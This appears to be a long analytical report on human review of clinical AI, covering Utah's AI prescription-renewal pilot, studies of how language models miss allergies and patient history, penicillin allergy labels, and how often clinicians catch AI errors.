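The investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel co-wrote an article arguing that keeping humans in the loop may eventually make care worse. They predict that AI alone could outperform both physicians and physicians who use AI, according to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Some studies of complex medical reasoning already suggest this, but *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cautions that they do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

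The argument for unreviewed use in limited tasks requires only that the task is routine, errors are rarely serious, and delay itself does harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes roughly this case for prescription renewals in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). New patients in the state may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also cites research that associates failure to take medication as prescribed with about 125,000 US deaths a year. That figure overstates what faster renewals could prevent, because people stop taking medicines for many reasons besides an expired prescription.

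According to the memorandum, a covering clinician in ordinary primary care often works through a queue of renewal requests with little individual review of recent tests, although the office concedes that precise national data are limited. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. If approval is often a formality, removing it makes renewals only slightly less safe. The BMJ critics make a similar observation about hurried review, but they use it to argue for better safeguards.

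### What Utah's chatbot may renew

A 2024 Utah law lets the state temporarily suspend particular rules so that a company can test an AI service under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic, a New York start-up. The parties had signed the agreement the previous October. It runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

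The software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has prescribed it before. It may not start a treatment or change a dose. The list of about 190 drugs includes common blood pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the memorandum, drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

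A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database, and asks the patient about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent changes in health and whether the treatment is working. It can then approve the renewal, or pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict or raise a safety concern. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system, and either the pharmacist or the patient can also refer it to a physician.

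### When the checking stops, and who insures the software

The agreement reduces physicians' checks in three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out first and a physician reviews it afterwards.
- From then on, physicians review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

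Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would keep physicians involved for longer. Reaching that number is not enough either way, because the state says the system must show consistent safety before it advances. The agreement lists how often physicians agree with the software as one of the measures, but sets no minimum rate. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* reported that a doctor still had to approve every renewal.

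Doctronic carries malpractice insurance that, according to Becker's Hospital Review, holds the AI system to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue. It also protects clinicians from certain state disciplinary actions if they only lend their name to a renewal and have no direct contact with the patient.

Doctronic's own terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

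### Results so far

TechTarget also reports the state's figures for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of cases and overcautious in 31%. For every 1,000 requests, those percentages work out roughly as follows:

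| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720 requests) | 655 | 65 |
| Refer to a physician (280 requests) | 193 | 87 |

The 65 renewals in the top row matter most for the later phases. In these cases the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. Without prior review, the prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy. Perhaps few of them are dangerous. On its status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported after about three months that nobody had notified it of a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the reported disagreements "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. A separate team that tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

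The 91% agreement rate is weaker evidence of the software's safety than it appears. Physicians judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem it had never asked about. They were also reviewing a finished recommendation, which makes automation bias more likely. If review is as unreliable as the BMJ critics believe, then reviewers' agreement cannot show that the software is safe to use without review. In a better test, physicians would question a sample of patients themselves, without seeing the software's recommendations, and their decisions would then be compared with the software's.

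The state did not have robust evidence of benefit at the time of its update either, since it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, which tested diagnosis and treatment plans and did not examine renewals. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah should have demanded data on renewals first, as Perrone (2026) reports for the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

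Utah has nevertheless extended the approach. On 5 October 2026 it announced three more pilots, including one in which an app from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The app may choose only among eight creams and other topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Physicians check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are issued and for the next 400 afterwards, then at least 10% each month. This time the state set a numerical test. To advance, the app must reach 95% agreement with physicians and miss no case that required immediate referral, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91% would have fallen short, although its system handles a much wider range of drugs.

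### The physicians' objections

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service was live. In a letter dated 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked for the service to be suspended immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, checking for side effects, new drug interactions and signs that the medicine no longer works. Without that reassessment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

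Alan Smith, the board's chair, told Perrone that blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. When he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical situation has changed. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug caused it. The AMA warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes", and its chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians.

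Officials refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they replied that the service already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. This reply addresses the board's objection only for the first phase. The pilot is meant to test whether Utah can do without prior review, and the board was asking what would protect patients without it.

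The state's own memorandum offers more support for review. It acknowledges that a pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has received, but may not show recent kidney tests, a new pregnancy, an allergic reaction after one dose, or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. It also acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term illness, the area in which Doctronic works. The office still chose not to require access to patients' health records, because doing so would exclude people without a regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note why any patients decline.

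One of the office's reasons for that choice was that the drugs most sensitive to recent test results were already off the list. Yet the same memorandum proposes that Doctronic have current lab results before renewing certain blood thinners, and a blood test on file for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The safe list was evidently harder to write than the original agreement implied, and the objecting physicians helped correct it. HealthDay reports that the state has since dropped two drugs.

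Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, attributes the resistance mainly to health workers' economic fears. Physicians do have an interest in keeping the work. In a Sermo survey cited by eMarketer, 99% said that physicians should retain final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, but a widely held view can still be wrong. Still, renewing a blood thinner for someone with an ulcer is dangerous even if the physician who points out the danger has an interest in keeping the work.

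### The questions that divide the three views

Supporters of review, the BMJ critics and the advocates of unreviewed use disagree about four things, one of which is what the clinician knows that the model does not. Smith's objection is based on a doctor who sees the patient again and asks about the past six months. A doctor who approves refills from a queue may know less than a chatbot that has just asked about side effects, so the clinician's extra knowledge can vary between tasks and even between two ways of doing the same task.

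They also disagree about how often reviewers catch errors. Supporters of review need reviewers to catch enough errors to justify the time, while the BMJ critics expect them to catch too few for anyone to treat the clinician as a failsafe. Advocates of unreviewed use can accept that reviewers catch errors fairly often if the remaining errors are mild.

Any assessment of whether review improves results overall also has to count delays and the times clinicians wrongly override the model. In Utah, a full count would include both patients who ran out of medicine while waiting for an appointment and patients who received a renewal they should not have had.

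The last question is who should bear the blame. The endocrinologist could face a claim for rejecting a warning she had no way to check. In Utah's acne pilot, each prescription will carry a clinician's name even after the software starts issuing prescriptions no clinician has seen.

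## Why a model misses an allergy or a detail of the history

A fact that should decide the treatment can fail to affect a model's output in five ways. One is a gap in the data, like the one Utah's officials acknowledged in pharmacy databases. Telling the five apart matters because a remedy for one can be useless for another, and because clinicians have a lasting advantage over software in only some of them.

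### Five ways to lose a decisive fact

Sometimes nobody wrote the fact down, as in the dog-bite example. Partial entries are also common. Hutchinson, Tariq and Denman (2026), in *P62 Penicillin allergy de-labelling as part of medication history taking*, report that many pharmacy technicians at Leeds hospitals find the questions for a full allergy history too clinical, so they record only a brief, incomplete one. Most record systems make the details of a reaction optional. According to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, 30–50% of allergy labels lack the information a clinician needs to judge the risk. An entry that reads only "penicillin" could refer to a near-fatal collapse or an upset stomach, and no model can determine which from the entry alone.

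In other cases somebody recorded the fact, but in a place the software doesn't receive. Antibody results and doctors' notes often hold information about allergies that never reaches the allergy section. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave an LLM the coded entries from family doctors' records, without the doctors' free-text notes or complete hospital records. The LLM recommended urgently starting insulin for a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes and no insulin prescription on file. She must already have been taking it, probably supplied by a hospital clinic, since people with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without it.

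A fact can also reach the model and have no effect. *RxEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests how LLMs choose drugs for a patient, includes 137 cases in which one of two Google models picked a drug listed in the patient's allergy field. When the researchers ran those questions again with the allergy list repeated word for word at the end of the prompt, 117 of the errors disappeared. Some might have disappeared on any second run, because an LLM's answers vary. Still, a drop of 85% suggests that the models had the medical knowledge they needed, and that the allergy field, near the start of a long prompt, had too little influence on the answer.

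A model may pick up a fact and still give the standard advice. In the NHS study, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The LLM flagged each one as missing and recommended restarting it. The reviewing clinician thought stopping them had been appropriate planning for the end of her life. The sepsis alert in the Hart case may have failed in the same way. The output alone rarely shows whether a model lost a fact or gave it too little weight. One way to find out is to repeat the fact at the end of the prompt, as *RxEval* did.

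Finally, the record itself may be wrong, as with the healthy Londoner's diabetes diagnosis and the mistaken penicillamine allergies. A model that uses every word of such a record will still give the wrong answer, and its reasons will look well supported.

### The NHS medication-safety study

Most research on medical LLMs uses invented patients or exam questions. Normand and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI unit and several universities, instead used the records of 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside. They asked gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, to review each selected patient's medicines, list any safety problems and propose a specific action. The model had no access to drug reference books and answered in one pass.

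The researchers selected 300 patients and excluded 23 because of poor data. A third of the 300 had triggered one of ten standard warning rules for risky prescribing. Another third resembled them in age and number of medicines but had triggered none, and the rest came from the wider group of patients without a warning. A clinician with expertise in medication safety judged the system's output for the remaining 277.

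The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action. The system flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%, and raised no concern in 59 of the other 71, a specificity of 83.1%. These figures measure only whether the system noticed that something was wrong. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of the 206 patients, and its proposed action was fully right in 71 of those 121. Counting the 59 patients it correctly cleared, the system's output was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%.

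The researchers sorted 178 failures in 148 patients into five patterns:

| Pattern | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence on uncertain information | 51 | A woman on the contraceptive pill had a pregnancy recorded five months earlier. The system advised stopping the pill at once, without first checking whether she was still pregnant. |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | An 80-year-old without diabetes had blood pressure that was acceptable at that age. The system called it untreated hypertension. |
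| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | A woman took a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg ramipril tablet to reach a dose that no single tablet provides. The system advised stopping one as a duplicate. |
| Getting a medical fact wrong | 25 | The system treated Monomil XL, a heart drug, as an opioid in one patient and as containing a blood thinner in another. |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe route to it | 23 | The system advised a woman to stop an unsuitable contraceptive first and discuss alternatives afterwards, which left her at risk of pregnancy. |

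Only the 25 factual errors came from faulty medical knowledge. The other 153, about six times as many, were contextual. A better drug database could have corrected the mistakes about Monomil XL, but it would not have helped in the case of the woman whose pregnancy might have ended.

The clinician in this study saw only the record the system had received, whereas in the Hart case a nurse saw a catheter at the bedside. The clinician worked out from a glucose sensor and a diagnosis that the diabetic woman must be getting insulin somewhere, and from two tablet strengths that somebody had intended an in-between dose. A 95-year-old man had two similar blood pressure drugs on his list, with a note that he would take one only until the other came back in stock. The system warned of a dangerous duplication, but the clinician understood the note. The clinician caught these errors through judgement,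 so clinicians can have an advantage over the software even when both have the same information.

The researchers judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm if someone had followed the advice without review, and 43.5% only mild harm. They rated one as potentially severe. A 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking verapamil, which can worsen heart failure, and the system advised stopping it immediately without asking why she was taking it. She also had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and verapamil was probably keeping her heart rate down.

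### How far the NHS results can be trusted

A single clinician judged every patient after seeing the system's answer, which invites automation bias. To estimate the effect, the researchers ran the system ten times on each patient. It flagged most of the same patients again, but only 62.9% of the previously unflagged patients stayed unflagged. They calculated that a system this variable should agree with the clinician about 87.8% of the time on whether a patient had a problem. The observed agreement was 95.7%, and they attribute at least the 7.9-percentage-point difference to the clinician seeing the output. The perfect sensitivity therefore needs particular caution, because a problem that both the system and the clinician overlooked would not count as a miss.

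Some of the overconfidence may also have come from the researchers' instructions. The researchers told the model to recommend specific actions and not to write, for example, "refer to specialist" without a further step. The clinician then faulted the model for telling a patient to pause methotrexate, a drug for severe arthritis, without consulting the specialist who had prescribed it. A prompt that allowed the model to ask for information might have prevented some of the 51 failures in that group. The duplicate tablets are harder to explain this way, because the instructions stated that doctors commonly combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

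Two other things limit what the study can show about current tools. Neither the system nor the clinician had the free-text notes, which might have explained why the frail woman had stopped her heart drugs. The secure computing environment could not run the largest models available in 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since.

### Antibiotics before surgery

Patients often receive an antibiotic just before an operation to prevent wound infection. The right choice depends on the operation, the patient's weight and any allergies, and hospitals have written guidelines for it, so the task should suit software. Andrews and colleagues tested an LLM on it in a paper published in the *Internal Medicine Journal* in June 2026. They gave it 20 simulated operations and asked local clinicians to judge its advice on drug, dose and timing. According to a summary by Omnicuris, an education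 site for doctors, every dose was correct, but only 70% of the timing advice and 45% of the citations were accurate.

The clinicians found a clinically significant risk in 10% of the scenarios. One error was leaving out a drug against anaerobic bacteria, which live without oxygen and are common in the bowel. Another was failing to recommend a further dose during a long operation, when the first is wearing off. In both cases, the standard plan should have changed because of a feature of the operation rather than an allergy.

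Ten per cent of 20 scenarios is only two, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to about 32%. Omnicuris concludes that clinician oversight remains indispensable, but surgical teams also depart from the guidelines fairly often. NEJM Clinician reports that care departed from at least one guideline recommendation for 26% of 119,000 adults who had operations at 37 US institutions. The antibiotic was not the recommended one in 13%, and redosing was inadequate in 5%. These results can't be used to rank LLMs against surgical teams, because many departures from a guideline are harmless and some are deliberate. But a clinician who corrects an LLM's surgical plan may replace it with one that has its own faults.

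Restricting the model to the right guideline doesn't remove the problem. EMJ's *AI Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Clinical Promise* describes a chatbot that could answer only from one hospital's antibiotic guidelines. Its recommendations were generally accurate, but it still made clinically relevant errors, and the researchers did not consider it safe for routine use.

### Most people labelled allergic to penicillin are not

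Penicillin allergy labels are usually wrong, which complicates counting every ignored allergy as an error, as this report has so far. About 10% of US patients have a penicillin allergy label. Olans, Witt and colleagues (2025) state in *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy "safety alert" with beta-lactam medication history* that 90% of these labels prove inaccurate on testing. *Impact Assessment of the Allergy Fact Checker, a Clinical Decision Support Tool*, the plan for a trial of software that helps staff remove mistaken labels, cites 95–99% in US and Australian studies and 77–91% in the European Union.

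On the US and Australian figures, 10 to 50 of every 1,000 labelled patients are truly allergic. A model that ignored every label would put them at risk of a potentially fatal reaction, but if it followed every label, at least 950 others would miss out on drugs they could safely take. The substitutes carry risks too. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* links the label to the use of more toxic antibiotics, longer hospital stays, more wound infections and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread over many patients, and clinicians rarely trace a wound infection back to an allergy entry made decades earlier.

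An allergy label can be wrong because staff recorded nausea as an allergy or because the patient repeated a family story. The label tends to stay even if the same record shows that the patient later took penicillin without trouble. Hospitals can test patients and delete the label, but Olans and colleagues report that 36–49% of those inpatients have it again within a year.

The details in the record are also unreliable, so a model can't depend on them to separate dangerous labels from harmless ones. AJMC's *Misalignment Between EHR Penicillin Allergy Flags, Allergist Assessments Signals Need for Improved Documentation* (2026) reports on 230 patients at a US allergy clinic. The record flagged 107 patients as high-risk, but only one had that classification from an allergist. Of the 119 patients who had an allergy test, 118 tested negative, and 60 of those had a high-risk flag. The one patient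 who tested positive had no high-risk flag. One positive test at one clinic can't establish how often the record misses a true allergy, but the 60 false warnings show that a high-risk flag is weak evidence of danger.

Doctors used to believe that 8–10% of patients with a penicillin allergy would also react to cephalosporins, a related class of antibiotics. Olans and colleagues give current figures of 1% for patients with an unverified allergy and 2% for those with a positive skin test. The Cleveland Clinic tutorial's pneumonia example presents an AI's choice of a cephalosporin as a mistake, but on these figures it may have been reasonable for a patient with a mild, unverified allergy. If so, the doctor who replaced it with levofloxacin was not correcting an error. Anyone counting catches and wrong overrides therefore has to decide first how far to trust an allergy label.

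### What a good reviewer asks

Consider an invented patient, a 58-year-old man about to have a hip replaced. His record reads "penicillin: reaction unknown." The AI system proposes vancomycin instead of cefazolin, the cephalosporin that surgeons would normally use. Signing would be easy, because the output respects the allergy and looks cautious. A good reviewer would treat the label as a question for the patient:

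- **What happened, and how soon after the dose?** Hives, swelling or wheezing within an hour or so suggest a true allergy. Nausea alone does not. A blistering rash days later can be a sign of a rare and dangerous reaction, and would be a reason to avoid related drugs until a specialist has advised.
- **How long ago was it, and did it need treatment?** Many people lose the allergy over the years. PEN-FAST, a short scoring rule validated in adults, combines the timing, type and treatment of the reaction to find low-risk patients who can take a supervised test dose without a skin test.
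- **Has he taken a penicillin since?** He may not know that amoxicillin is one, so the reviewer should ask about it by name and look through his old prescriptions.
- **How closely is the proposed drug related, and what would he lose by avoiding it?** Passalacqua, Knefelkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes From the Use of Cefazolin for Surgical Prophylaxis in Patients Allergic to Penicillin*, conclude that their results support using cefazolin even in patients with a history of anaphylaxis.

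The same record and AI output can call for different decisions, depending on what the man tells the reviewer. If he says that penicillin upset his stomach as a child and that he took amoxicillin for a tooth infection last year, the reviewer can reject vancomycin, order cefazolin and correct the record. If he says that his throat swelled last spring and he needed adrenaline, the label is probably right, and the reviewer should follow the hospital's allergy policy or call an allergist before choosing an antibiotic.

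Olans and colleagues cite more than a dozen studies, covering over 2,000 patients labelled allergic to penicillin, in which treatment with penicillins or related drugs caused no deaths or serious complications. Those patients had first been screened for risk, so the studies support asking screening questions but don't justify ignoring the label.

The reviewers in the NHS examples would need to ask similar questions about other parts of the history. They would need to check whether a recorded fact is still true, as with the five-month-old pregnancy, and find out why a patient was prescribed a drug before they stop it, as with verapamil. They would also need to know whether another clinic prescribes something the record omits, and what would protect the patient between one treatment and the next. A reviewer can answer some of these questions from the file, but others need a phone call or a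 conversation.

### Would better records, better models or a fixed check be enough?

Critics of clinician review can reply that hospitals should fix the software instead of asking people to catch its mistakes. They could give it fuller records, use a stronger model, or add a fixed check that compares every proposed drug with the allergy list. The three remedies work on different failures:

| How the fact is lost | Fuller records | Stronger model | Fixed allergy check |
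|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded it | No help | Helps only if the software asks the patient | No help |
| The software did not receive it | Solves it | Helps if the software can search for more | Helps only if the allergy list is connected |
| It had no effect in a long input | May make it worse | Probably helps | Solves it for listed allergies |
| A guideline overrode it | Helps if notes give the reason | May help, unproven | No help |
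| The record is wrong | Helps if other entries contradict it | Helps if it notices the contradiction | Enforces the error |

Fuller records would have helped with the woman on insulin, whose hospital prescriptions were missing. But they could also make inputs longer, and the *RxEval* errors involved a fact that was present in a long input. The NHS system also did worse on complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score fell from 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines to 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

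The evidence on stronger models is mixed. *RxEval* found 70 allergy errors by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 by the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the newer model showed no improvement, though both are among Google's smaller, faster models. In the NHS study, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 on an automated version of the test, and a smaller model from the same family scored 0.334. Giving the larger model more time to reason lowered its score to 0.435, but this small drop may not mean much, because the answer key came from a clinician who had seen the best-scoring version's outputs.

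The best result for software comes from a hospital in Bucharest. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) compared doctors' prescriptions in the first 24 hours of 493 real admissions with an LLM's later recommendations based on data from the same period. The researchers had set rules in advance for when a patient's condition justified certain powerful antibiotics. Doctors broke those rules in 17.0% of admissions and the LLM in 4.9%. In the 158 cases where laboratory results allowed a comparison, the LLM's choice would have been active against the patient's bacteria in 110 and the doctors' in 97, so the LLM's lower rate of rule-breaking was not simply the result of choosing weaker drugs that wouldn't work.

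This is evidence against assuming that a clinician's judgement is better, but it has limits that bear directly on missed details. Staff had extracted the relevant data from the charts by hand, so the model did not have to find the important facts in a long record. The rules covered overuse of powerful antibiotics and did not test whether the LLM took allergies into account. No patient received the LLM's treatment, so its effect on patients is unknown. The doctors may have had good reason to choose broad-spectrum antibiotics, because too weak an antibiotic can be fatal in a severe infection.

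*AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a systematic review with searches up to June 2026, found only ten eligible studies of AI advice on antibiotics for hospital patients, three of which covered systems in clinical use. No published test seems to have counted the allergies that the strongest 2026 models miss when given complete, real records. It is therefore an open question whether those models still make the NHS system's mistakes, and results from 2025 should not be taken to settle it.

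A fixed check is the most reliable way to catch a correctly recorded allergy. It compares the drug with a list, so the length of the record doesn't matter and the result is the same every time. A properly configured check should have stopped the 137 choices in *RxEval*. When the task is narrow enough, rules can even make the recommendation. *OPTIMIS PRO* (McIntyre, Esmail and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in a Toronto hospital network that chooses surgical antibiotics based on the operation, the patient's weight, their allergy status, and whether they carry MRSA, a resistant bacterium. The team had to work out a recommendation for each of about 3,046 operations.

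The same consistency becomes a fault when the record is wrong. According to Olans and colleagues, standard penicillin alerts appear for any recorded penicillin reaction, including nausea, often even when the drug ordered is a cephalosporin, and don't show when the patient has since taken a related drug safely. Clinicians dismiss many allergy alerts, so they can miss a true warning among the false ones. Olans and colleagues propose showing the allergy label beside the patient's history with these drugs and removing the automatic warning for cephalosporins. Both changes would make the check more accurate, but a clinician would still have to judge what it shows.

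Prescribing rules outside allergy have a similar limit, and work best where almost no exception is safe. Among 73 NHS patients who had triggered a standard warning rule, the clinician agreed in 51 cases that the problem needed action and disagreed in 22. Agreement was 100% for certain heart drugs in heart failure and for anti-inflammatory painkillers in people with a stomach ulcer, both clear dangers, but only 50% for a rule about missing liver tests in patients on methotrexate.

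A hospital that uses clinical AI to recommend drugs should therefore run a fixed allergy check on every recommendation instead of relying on a tired clinician to compare two lists. This would remove most of the clinician's advantage on recorded allergies, but clinicians would still be better at judging whether a recorded allergy is real and at finding out what nobody wrote down. That remaining advantage may also shrink, since Utah's chatbot already asks patients about allergies and side effects before renewing a prescription. Researchers could measure it by having software and clinicians separately question the same patients with recorded allergies, then comparing both sets of answers with allergy test results.

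## How often reviewers catch errors, and what raises the rate

A clinician may be able to judge whether an allergy is real, or find out what nobody wrote down, but this protects the patient only if the clinician does it before accepting the output. In experiments with errors known to the researchers, primary care doctors let through about two thirds of the wrong message drafts. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses between a quarter and four fifths of the time, depending largely on how the software presented them. There is less evidence from real care, and no published test seems to measure how often clinicians catch errors made by the strongest 2026 models.

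### Four wrong drafts among eighteen

The most direct test concerns replies to patients. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Each physician received 18 simulated patient messages with an AI-drafted reply to each, and could edit the reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained an error, and each error called for a different kind of check:

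| Error in the draft | What a physician needed to do to catch it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt drug name | Read the name letter by letter, or compare it with the patient's drug list |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Know the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Judge the patient's symptoms before accepting the reply |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | Recognise a life-threatening complication of diabetes from the symptoms described |

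Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the wrong drafts, and only one corrected all four. The child with ketoacidosis was among the hardest cases, although the signs were typical. Only five physicians noticed the problem, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent a given wrong draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 failed to fix the error, four to eight must have edited the draft but left the error in. They may have softened the tone or added a sentence about follow-up. A hospital that treated every edited draft as properly reviewed would have counted those replies as successes.

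The physicians did not seem to realise how much they had missed. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

The experiment had only 20 physicians, so a miss rate of 65% on one error is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 41% to 85%. No patient was at risk, and the physicians did not know the people they were writing to, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong. If wrong drafts are much rarer in practice, physicians have less reason to stay alert there.

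The study also had no comparison group of physicians writing their own replies. Some physicians might have mistaken the ketoacidosis for a stomach bug without seeing a draft. The results therefore show how poorly review worked as a safeguard, but not how many of the errors the drafts caused.

### What bad advice did to trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual references. Half the physicians, the comparison group, had access to unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations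 for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

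The 73.3% score is not a catch rate, because it covers all six cases and three of them contained no error to catch. If the second group did as well as the first on those three, it averaged about 62% on the misleading cases. That figure would not be a catch rate either, because consulting the AI was optional. About 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician, and a physician who never opened a wrong recommendation could score well without rejecting anything. A physician could also earn marks for sensible next steps while accepting the wrong diagnosis.

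The trial measures how much worse physicians did with bad AI advice than with good advice. It had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the misled physicians would have done better alone. The course clearly didn't stop bad advice from misleading physicians, but we can't tell whether it helped, since everyone had taken it.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Two experiments with radiologists come closer to a true catch rate, because they recorded what the doctors decided each time the software was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the earlier one, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with a suggested rating beside each image. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten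 suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and to 45.5% among the most experienced. Expertise helped considerably, but the most experienced group still got more than half of these mammograms wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the AI product did not exist.

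Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received real output from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with the model's own errors left in. The output took one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

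Radiologists went along with a wrong diagnosis far more often when the software gave a ranked list. They adopted the wrong first item in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% when the software gave only a diagnosis and 30% when it gave step-by-step reasoning. The right answer was lower on the list in three of the seven cases whose first item was wrong.

Radiologists also wrongly overrode correct diagnoses, in 6% to 9% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 10% to 19% with a bare diagnosis and 12% to 25% with the list. The list was the worst format both for catching errors and for keeping correct diagnoses. These percentages rest on few cases, since GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format. Radiologists may also have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, so the rate at which they rejected wrong diagnoses is an upper limit on the catch rate.

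### Catches in real care

The Kenyan clinics described earlier still offer the nearest thing to a catch rate from real consultations. Clinicians there did not adopt the LLM's advice in 42% of the cases in which it was potentially harmful. Set beside the experiments, that result is unremarkable:

| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Wrong outputs corrected or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 US primary care physicians | Drafted replies in a simulation | About 33% corrected |
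| 27 radiologists | Suggested mammogram ratings | 20–46% corrected, rising with experience |
| 77 US radiologists with AI advice | Diagnoses from scans | 69–75% rejected (bare diagnosis), 70% (with reasoning), 20–37% (ranked list) |
| Clinicians in Kenya | Advice in real consultations | 42% not adopted |

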